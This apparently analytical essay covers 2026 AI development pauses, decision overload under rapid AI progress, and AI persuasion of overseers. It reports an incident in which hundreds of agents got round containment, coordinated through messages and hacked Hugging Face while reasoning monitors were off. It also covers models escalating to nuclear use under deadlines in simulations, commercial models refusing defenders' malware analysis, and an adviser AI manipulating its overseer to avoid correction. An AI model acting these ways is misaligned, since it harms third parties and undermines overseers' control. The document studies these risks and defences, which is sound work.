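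He was less confident about how long people on Earth would have. He had imagined ten years or more, perhaps a generation, for reflection, but conceded this might not be realistic. His best guess was that some people would take years or decades, protected by earlier agreements that spared them a huge competitive loss for moving slowly. He did not think this guess was very likely to be right. People would have to reach those agreements quickly, so even on this hopeful view they would need to settle some important matters before they had time to reflect at leisure.

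### The pauses of 2026

AI companies began to face a version of this choice in 2026, although they paused mainly to improve safety and security rather than to work out what they wanted. In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition follows from the selection argument, because a company with a large lead can pause for a while and stay ahead.

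Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article.

Other pauses followed accidents. In July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. By its own account, it also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got round network restrictions, OpenAI paused further training and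 other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies lost training time through these decisions, and OpenAI also lost a product launch.

### Asking everyone to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that the whole industry should slow down. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. It would also give the public more time to deliberate. He linked his proposal to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

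His plan had three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and evaluators can inspect a company without slowing it down. The steps that would slow development depended on others taking part.

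Amodei also wanted to keep China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he favoured restrictions on advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of models. In the illustration, chip restrictions limit a rival that has not agreed to pause. Protection against copying keeps a rival from closing the gap easily, which makes it safer for the leader to pause but means that everyone behind it loses more by pausing.

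The leaders of several rival companies supported the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit independent evaluators. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had told employees he was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not coordinate. The same fear makes hunters in a stag hunt settle for rabbits. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but the race between companies would largely continue.

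Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

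Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow. He agreed that unregulated competition was dangerous, but didn't want the companies to police themselves. Rivals also have reason to be suspicious, because if everyone slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Anthropic's proposal could still be sincere, since a leader that fears an accident would ask for a shared slowdown, as would one that wants to preserve its position.

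### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred others. It also began testing a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the next generation.

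Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the illustration's numbers, if one of two equal competitors paused for six weeks, it would end up with 44 per cent of the total.

He wanted Congress to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, on every frontier company. If each doubling required one new generation of AI, and nothing else advanced during the wait, 90 days would lengthen the doubling time from four months to about seven. A rival under that law would then grow about 3.3-fold in a year instead of eightfold, and someone who paused for the whole year would keep 23 per cent of the total instead of 11.

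Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It also argues that a leading company can influence others to adopt safer practices. For instance, when recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, other companies become interested in it. On this view, a company that falls behind loses some of its influence over other companies' safety practices.

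The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races in order to set a good example also encourages others to race. He pointed out that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place. If that influence declines only slightly with rank, Anthropic could wait longer than it has without losing much of it.

### Whether rivals gained

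Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents, as Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic's delay in training its next model cannot have affected how those Gemini models compared with the models Anthropic already had, because that training would only have begun in November. Any loss would appear in 2027, when the delayed model comes out later than it otherwise would have.

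Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. The newsletter's author still believes Anthropic did postpone something, because it had mentioned a delay of more than a month in documents for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same documents, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Meanwhile, it kept releasing models, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

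Even with perfect records, the pauses of 2026 would be hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in the summer, so neither is a clean comparison for the other. Most of the pauses lasted weeks and covered only some activities. Moving staff to safety research may also produce better models later, and one good idea or one failed training run could mask a six-week gap.

Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work in January. A long extension while Google and OpenAI carried on would be a much better test of how pausing affects a company.

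## When events outpace human decisions

Delaying a model by six weeks gives people six more weeks to think, but how much they can settle in that time depends on how many decisions they face. AI could greatly increase that number because it speeds up research, trade and military planning, which lead to important decisions such as whether to ban a new weapon or who may claim a new resource. The people making these decisions still read, argue and vote at much the same pace as before.

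If choices arrive faster than people can make them, a backlog builds up. Overseers can spend less time on each choice or leave some until events settle them. They can also let AI decide, but overseers that haven't worked out what they want can't give it good instructions.

If an overseer has rivals, slowing down its own AI doesn't help much, because the rivals' AI keeps producing events that the overseer has to respond to.

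### The human share of a decision

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a task becomes when they speed up only part of it. The law also applies to decisions. If human judgment takes up a share h of the time a decision takes, and AI does everything else s times as fast, the whole decision becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast.

Suppose a government takes 100 days to make a major decision. Its staff spend 80 days gathering facts and drafting options, and ministers spend 20 days weighing them. If AI makes the staff work instant, the decision still takes 20 days, so the government decides only five times as fast.

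| Human share of the time | Speed-up if AI does the rest ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |

Now suppose major decisions arrive every 10 days instead of every 100. In 200 days the ministers face 20 decisions but have time to weigh only ten properly. They could halve the time they give each decision, or take the usual 20 days for each of ten and leave the other ten to AI or to chance. If they do neither, the backlog grows by ten decisions every 200 days.

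The numbers are invented. A government could avoid some of the problem by appointing more people, since two committees can settle twice as many unrelated questions as one. Adding people helps less when the questions depend on each other, or when only a president or an electorate has the authority to answer them.

### A century in a decade

Choices might arrive quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years unless people agree to slow it down.

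Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability takes a tenth as much computing power each year and the hardware available to run models grows 2.5-fold. This makes little difference while AI contributes little to research. But if AI did as much research as all humans together, and the trend held for one more year, total research effort would grow about 13-fold in that year.

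Progress would rise by less than research effort, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder and researchers who work side by side get in each other's way. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort must grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress in that time. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or roughly ten-million-fold over the decade.

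That leaves a margin of a thousand, but extra thinking may not make up for a shortage of something else. Amdahl's law applies to research too. If a drug trial has to last three years, a million brilliant AI researchers will still wait three years for the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics, computing and simulation could advance quickly while medicine lags. They also expect AI to design better experiments and learn more from old data. If they are right, the fields that need the fewest physical tests, probably including cyber security, would be the first to produce more decisions than people can make.

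MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In this compressed timeline, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. History would take the same course in less time if people also thought and negotiated ten times as fast, but they would not speed up that much. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people's position to living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

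### How fast AI is improving

When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the length of task that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

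With a seven-month doubling time, task length grows 3.3-fold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at 4.2 months and about 17-fold at 89 days. The 89-day estimate needs some caution, because a correction that METR published in March 2026 lowered the results of recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours.

None of these figures measures how many choices reach a government or a company's board. A single new weapon could raise dozens of political questions, while a model that can do a week's programming unaided may raise none. Task length shows how fast one cause of the surplus is growing, but nobody has a comparable measure of the surplus itself.

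### Whether judgment can keep up

Wei Dai expects AI to widen the gap between technical progress and progress in philosophy, including the thinking people use to work out what they want. Engineers can test an AI's design by building it, so they can push AI hard without losing touch with reality, but philosophers have no such test. Dai also expects developers to spend more on technical ability, because customers will pay more for it.

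One critic objected that technology would outrun philosophy even without AI, so Dai had to show that AI makes the gap grow *faster*. The critic doubted this because experiments are slow and produce little data, whereas philosophers have left a lot of writing for AI to learn from. If AI developed somewhat as humans did, it might also have a similar mix of abilities. The critic even thought the gap might narrow, since humans are only just capable of philosophy and there is more room for improvement there.

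Dai answered that scientists have written far more than philosophers and also have experiments. He added that people don't know how humans became able to do philosophy, so they shouldn't count on AI acquiring the ability the same way. The critic called this a strong argument and admitted to having no good arguments for optimism, though neither of them had measurements to settle the matter.

Their argument was mostly about what AI can do, but the human share of the work also matters. Suppose people supply 5 per cent of the time in technical work and 50 per cent in reflection. An AI equally good at both could make technical work up to 20 times as fast, but reflection at most twice as fast. This difference seems likely to last, because people can use a machine without understanding it but can't endorse a value without thinking about it. They could save time by accepting an AI's prediction of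 what they would conclude, but they would then be delegating the choice.

Dai gave Christiano an example of this time pressure. A trading partner makes an AI an offer that raises philosophical questions the AI can't answer, so the AI asks its owner for guidance. The trading partner claims that every second of delay weakens the owner's bargaining position because the owner's AI is falling behind. Even if the decline seems slow to the AI, it is fast for a person who has to read the offer.

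Christiano replied that an AI able to learn good answers to such questions could get the guidance during training, before any deal is offered. If it can't learn them, he saw no design that would easily avoid the time pressure. Guidance in advance would help with questions that people can foresee, but Dai worried about the ones that nobody yet recognises as questions.

Christiano also imagined an employee who thinks a hundred times faster than he does but is bad at philosophy. To save time, the employee would often have to act on rough guesses about Christiano's views. Christiano thought the damage would depend on how much those views mattered in the short term. Rough guesses would be good enough if most of the decisions were reversible.

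### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't put governments through real crises to study how deadlines affect them, so Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models act as the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Twelve games had an explicit deadline, and nine did not.

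Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and Payne gave them scores that the models did not see. Threatening nuclear moves began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850, while full nuclear war scored 1,000.

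GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline, with a median peak score of 900 compared with 175 in games without one. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of the others. It reached full nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation randomly turned a lesser attack into a bigger one. Payne included such accidents to represent the confusion of war.

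Claude, by contrast, peaked at around 850 with or without a deadline, so it had much less room to escalate. Half the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the limit. No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, and the mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting position.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He built each deadline into a particular scenario, so the stakes may have differed along with the time limit. He thinks the deadline was the main cause because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios.

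The deadlines also did not reduce the models' time to think, since the models went through the same stages every turn. But a losing model had information showing that it would soon lose for good. The results are therefore better evidence about how models act when their chance to avoid defeat is running out than about hurried thought. They suggest that an adviser can be very restrained until waiting means certain defeat, which matters to anyone who plans to judge an AI adviser by its behaviour in calm conditions. Human leaders might behave quite differently, partly because they fear nuclear war in a way that a model playing a game may not.

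### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, machines in the stock market acted faster than people could follow. According to a joint account that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published that September, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

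In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. People had no time to confer. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points during the day, mostly within a few minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price recovered. Some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled many of those trades.

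The regulators took almost five months to produce their account of the crash, and the futures exchange disputed the importance they gave to the selling program. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

The damage was limited because the exchange could stop everybody at once and the worst trades were reversible. Overseers of powerful AI might have no way to stop everybody at once, and they might face actions that cannot be reversed, such as a missile strike.

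### The attack on Hugging Face

In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, people's understanding lagged several days behind the actions of the OpenAI agents involved. The case shows how quickly capable agents can act and how long people may take to work out what happened. It is not evidence about whether obedient AI would be safe, because these agents were not corrigible. They got round the controls meant to contain them, and no person had ordered them to attack anything.

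OpenAI agents were taking a difficult test of hacking ability, and many of them were stuck. They found a way to leave messages for each other and looked for answers on outside systems. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

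Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports Hugging Face's dates for the start and end of the attack.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | The attack begins |
| 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | Agents gain high-level access to several groups of servers |
| 13 | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
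| 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 | OpenAI admits its involvement publicly |

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI's agents went from their first foothold to control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a week after the attack ended. It found out almost by chance, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen passwords and keys and was told they had already been revoked because the attackers had used them.

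If a government suffered a similar attack and felt it had to respond within a week, it might have to choose a target without knowing who was responsible. It could easily blame a rival for an attack that the rival's leaders had not ordered and did not yet know about.

Some of the delay came from OpenAI's habits rather than the limits of human thought, and better habits could have made it much shorter. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security incident in July did not realise how significant it was. OpenAI had left its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning switched off for these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

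Even so, speed made the work harder. Fortune reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An attacker that can make thousands of attempts with little effort needs only a few to succeed, and defenders have to find those few among the rest.

### Ways to gain time

AI also helped the defenders. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that Hugging Face's analysis agents reconstructed the attack within hours instead of days. The commercial models that the company tried first refused to analyse the malicious code, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), so it switched to GLM, an openly available model. Even with a detailed record of the attack, neither company knew whose agents were responsible until the two talked to each other.

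Faster analysis is worth having even if it can't remove the human share of a decision. Some of that share goes on things like waiting for permission, scheduling meetings and learning to use unfamiliar tools, rather than on reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. If half of the ministers' 20 days in the earlier example went on such delays, removing them would make the whole decision ten times as fast without cutting the time spent thinking.

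Another reply is that people can postpone many choices. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some technologies that will probably arrive late, and they want governments to agree that nobody will send probes to other stars for now. People could then decide who should own those stars with the help of much better AI advisers. But rivals would have to reach that agreement quickly, as they would the agreements that Christiano hopes will protect people who take years to reflect.

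Some opportunities also close early. Two rivals who don't know which of them will win may both prefer a guaranteed share of future power to a gamble on getting all of it, but once one has won, it no longer has that reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a small group could use AI of moderate ability to seize control of a country, long before anyone has a superhuman adviser to help prevent it. Postponement therefore works best for choices that are far off and that no overseer can make alone.

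Circuit breakers are a third way to gain time. Like the five-second halt in 2010, they stop events automatically until people can catch up. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the attack on Hugging Face. When its monitors raise the most severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown with no human involved. With such a rule, if people take too long to decide, the default is to pause the agents rather than let them continue.

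A circuit breaker can backfire if people see it coming. China introduced one for its stock market in January 2016, and it closed the market early on two of its first four trading days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. Regulators suspended the breaker within the week. Overseers who expected a freeze on AI development might likewise hurry to finish whatever it would forbid.

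The larger difficulty is that a circuit breaker stops only those connected to it. OpenAI can pause its own agents, and an exchange can halt trading for everyone on it, but no one can currently halt the AI of every company and state. An overseer that installs a breaker only on its own systems is in the same position as one that pauses alone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the change earlier to spread it over a longer period. If developers found better algorithms now, AI would have fewer easy improvements to find later, and the fastest stretch might be less extreme. People would also have useful AI advice for longer before they faced the hardest choices. But the proposal depends on early progress leaving less to discover later. If early discoveries lead to further ones, people would face the rush sooner, with less time to prepare.

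## How a rival's AI can work on the overseer

An overseer that gains time to reflect will spend some of it listening to other people, including its rivals. Those rivals can use their own AI to change what the overseer wants.

Corrigible AI gives a rival a reason to try to change the overseer's mind. The AI does what its overseer asks, so anyone who succeeds also redirects the AI and everything it manages. Suppose a government's AI runs its missile defences, and a rival persuades the president that the defences are about to provoke a war. The president orders the AI to switch them off. The AI may warn against this, but it obeys if the president insists.

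Both sides' AI systems could be perfectly corrigible in this case, because the conditions that Soares and colleagues set forbid an AI from manipulating its own programmers but not someone else's.

### Fragile overseers and catchy views

Christiano distinguishes two problems, one of which he calls persuasion as fragility. The overseer is a weak point in an otherwise strong system, and persuasion, like poison, is a way to attack it. Bodyguards can keep assassins away from a president fairly easily, but keeping arguments away is harder, because a president who hears no arguments also learns very little.

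The other problem is asymmetric persuasion, meaning that some views are easier to spread than others. A view might spread well because it is simple, flatters people, or includes a duty to recruit. Suppose that each year 2 per cent of the people who hold view A switch to view B, while 1 per cent of those who hold B switch to A. B ends up with two thirds of the people, however many start on each side. If AI makes both sides ten times as persuasive, B still ends up with two thirds, but half of the change takes about two years instead of 23.

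The asymmetry therefore remains even when both sides have equally good AI. It also doesn't depend on anyone intending harm, since everyone in the example could be arguing sincerely. Some views spread because the evidence favours them, so people who want to reach good conclusions can't simply stop persuasion.

### A reason to become smarter sooner

The possibility of manipulation gives overseers another reason to hurry. Christiano argues that if two people talk to each other while they reflect, each can gain by filtering what they say or playing on the other's fears. Whoever becomes smarter first will be better at doing this and at noticing it. Both therefore have a motive to increase their abilities quickly, even if each would rather go slowly. They may even hand decisions to AI that they have no good reason to trust.

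This pressure, unlike the pressure in the race models, would remain even if an overseer were guaranteed a share of all future resources, because a cleverer rival could persuade the overseer to use that share differently.

Christiano doesn't think intent alignment addresses the problem, because an overseer may want to manipulate a rival, and an aligned AI would try to help. He isn't sure there is any clean answer.

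### How persuasive AI is

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the model tried to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

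After an average of nine minutes, opinion in the typical condition moved 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the listener added less than half a point. Telling models to focus on information also made some of them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right under that instruction and 78 per cent under others.

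An overseer wouldn't need the biggest model to persuade a rival. A small, openly available model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 when a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the most persuasive of its possible replies. That put it level with a much larger commercial model.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations, and the three on political opinions used ten British policy questions. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the questions, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

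| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters tried again after studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI.

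The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words at the speed of a human typist. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and listeners were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

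### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 study surveyed its participants again after five to ten months. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also gone after about four and a half months. The two studies used different models and participants, so their results can't be combined to show how the effect declines over time, but most of it faded in both.

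For an irreversible choice, however, the effect has to last only until the overseer acts. Suppose an overseer will sign a permanent treaty if it is more than 50 per cent confident that the treaty is good, and that each point of agreement counts as a point of confidence. It begins at 40 per cent, and a rival's AI adds 13 points, so it signs at 53. If it had waited a month, only 40 per cent of the effect would have remained, and it would have refused at about 45 per cent. An overseer that began at 20 per cent would have refused in either case. Undecided overseers' decisions are therefore the easiest to change.

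### What the experiments leave open

The participants in these studies were members of the public taking online surveys. In the 2026 study, the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and little depended on their answers. A president or chief executive would usually know who was behind a message, have staff to check it, and care a great deal about getting the decision right. The experiments didn't test anyone in that position or give participants an AI adviser of their own.

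Some evidence hints that such a person would be harder to persuade. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among listeners who knew a lot about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points), though the better-informed listeners were not immune. Firm opinions may also help. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is much less than the shifts on policy questions, although the measures aren't strictly comparable.

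A guarded overseer might also ask why it should believe a rival. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* reviews five reasons to listen to someone you know wants to change your mind. The message may be harder to send if it is untrue, the two sides may share an interest, or the listener may be able to check the facts. The sender may also have a reputation to protect, or may have committed itself in advance to a rule about what it will report. Bitter enemies share few interests, so an overseer would mostly rely on what it could check. But a rival can choose which facts to send. If 50 facts favour a treaty and 50 count against it, a rival that sends only 37 facts from one side can still leave a false impression, even though each is true.

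Other differences would help the attacker. A rival could study one leader for years, approach her through people she trusts, and try again after each failure. The personalised messages in the 2025 study used a few facts about each participant, so the small benefit from personalising them is weak evidence of how well such an effort would work.

The results apply more directly to voters, most of whom have no staff to check what they read. A rival could try to influence the electorate instead of the president.

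### Defences and what they cost

Refusing all contact with rivals and their AI would be the safest way for an overseer to avoid manipulation, but the overseer would lose the chance to hear good objections or settle disagreements. A company has to talk to its customers to sell to them, and a democratic government would find it hard to cut its citizens off from foreign ideas without manipulating them itself.

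An overseer would lose less by limiting the length and speed of messages. AI lost its lead over the debaters when it had to write like them, so the overseer could accept only short written messages and take its time over each. It would still be exposed to an AI that persuades as well as a coached champion debater.

Warnings also take little effort to give. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests a short notice warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate. In one study, some participants also learned which side the model would take. The approach rests on the theory that people resist persuasion when they recognise the attempt. A label marking a message as AI-generated gives them less information, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research found no reduction in persuasion from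 such labels.

AI can also watch for manipulation during a conversation. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a separate AI that monitors the exchange and leaves the decision to the user. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on reasons and sound arguments, from manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits biases. This distinction is easier to apply to a forged document than to a flood of mostly accurate claims, the method that worked best in the experiments. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests explanations that appear when a chatbot uses a manipulative tactic, and warns that such notices could overwhelm people or teach them to distrust everything. That distrust might suit a rival, because an overseer that trusts nobody can't negotiate.

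Another kind of screening changes the message itself. In *Proactive Defense* (2025), one AI looks for fallacies in a text and another rewrites the text to correct them. The second AI is told to keep all the information and return the new version without explanation. A reader who sees only that version can't tell what the screener changed, and is in effect open to the screener's influence instead of the original writer's. An overseer could keep the original and ask for a list of changes, but then it would have more to read.

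A cooling-off rule would require the overseer to wait, perhaps for a month, between hearing from a rival and making an irreversible choice. This looks promising because the effects faded in both studies. The rule would have to bar further contact during the wait, or the rival could renew the effect.

Waiting also gives other rivals time to move. In the earlier illustration, acting at once was worth 20, and a rival that moved first left the overseer with −50. If one rival has a 5 per cent chance of moving during the month, and the overseer learns nothing from waiting, the delayed act is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 50 = 16.5. The loss of 3.5 is small for the protection gained. With five rivals who each have a 10 per cent chance of moving, the value falls to about −9, so cooling-off rules suit calm periods better than races.

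Christiano also suggests that people could split up and reflect separately, possibly for a very long time, before reuniting. They could still trade in the meantime, but they couldn't really learn from each other. Reuniting would also be difficult, because either side might have decided to treat the other as an enemy while they were apart. He mentions some exotic ways to rebuild trust, such as sharing detailed records of what each side did, or joining new communities whose members' histories everyone can check. A commenter on his proposal feared that small groups whose members trusted each other might reflect well but be unable to pass on what they learned, since outsiders would suspect manipulation.

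Finally, overseers could agree not to manipulate each other, or not to race to become smarter. Christiano thinks they may need to do this early, before they start to suspect someone of manipulating the agreement itself. A ban on false claims would be fairly easy to monitor in public messages, since an AI fact-checker's ratings in the 2025 study agreed closely with those of professionals. A ban on misleading selections of true claims would require much more judgment, and private conversations would be hard to inspect. Since small models can be highly persuasive, an agreement among the largest developers would leave out many others capable of manipulation.

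Any such norm would hurt some people more than others. Christiano points out that limits on advertising, for example, would disadvantage those with a lot of money to spend on it. They may try to use their advantage while they still can.

### The adviser's dilemma

Most of these defences rely on the overseer's own AI, which may be unable to correct a misleading message effectively without using the rival's methods. Suppose a rival's message has just moved the president 13 points towards switching off the missile defences, and her AI thinks the message is misleading. A short, balanced correction may have less effect than the message did. If her AI answers with 37 carefully chosen claims of its own, it may bring her back to where she started, but it will have used the same method as the rival, and her decision would then depend on which AI argued better.

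It seems possible to build an AI adviser that doesn't push people toward a view. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for one side changed people's political attitudes considerably, while models that only discussed the topic had no detectable effect. This result is reassuring about ordinary advice, but it doesn't show that neutral discussion can undo persuasion by someone else.

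The overseer could settle part of the problem in advance. A defender of corrigibility has argued that it is easy to stop a corrigible AI from using its persuasiveness on you, because you can tell it not to. While she is calm, the president could instruct her AI to check every claim, list the evidence that a message left out, and remind her what she thought a week ago, but not to recommend a decision. She would then have material for reaching her own answer without the AI trying to persuade her. This takes more time than accepting a recommendation, and she may not have that time in a crisis.

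Because the president can correct her AI adviser, a rival can attack it through her. The rival's best move may be to persuade her that the AI is biased or that its rules are too restrictive, so that she changes its instructions or switches it off. The AI can object, but if it objects too skilfully, it is manipulating her to avoid correction. Requiring a delay or a second person's consent before such changes take effect would make the attack harder, but it would also slow her down when the AI really was faulty.

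Even an honest adviser gains influence as people come to rely on it. If the president reads only her AI's summaries, its choice of what to include affects her views even when it doesn't argue for anything. This influence is less worrying than a rival's because her AI is trying to help her, but the resulting opinions are still not entirely her own.

### Would fixed values be safer?

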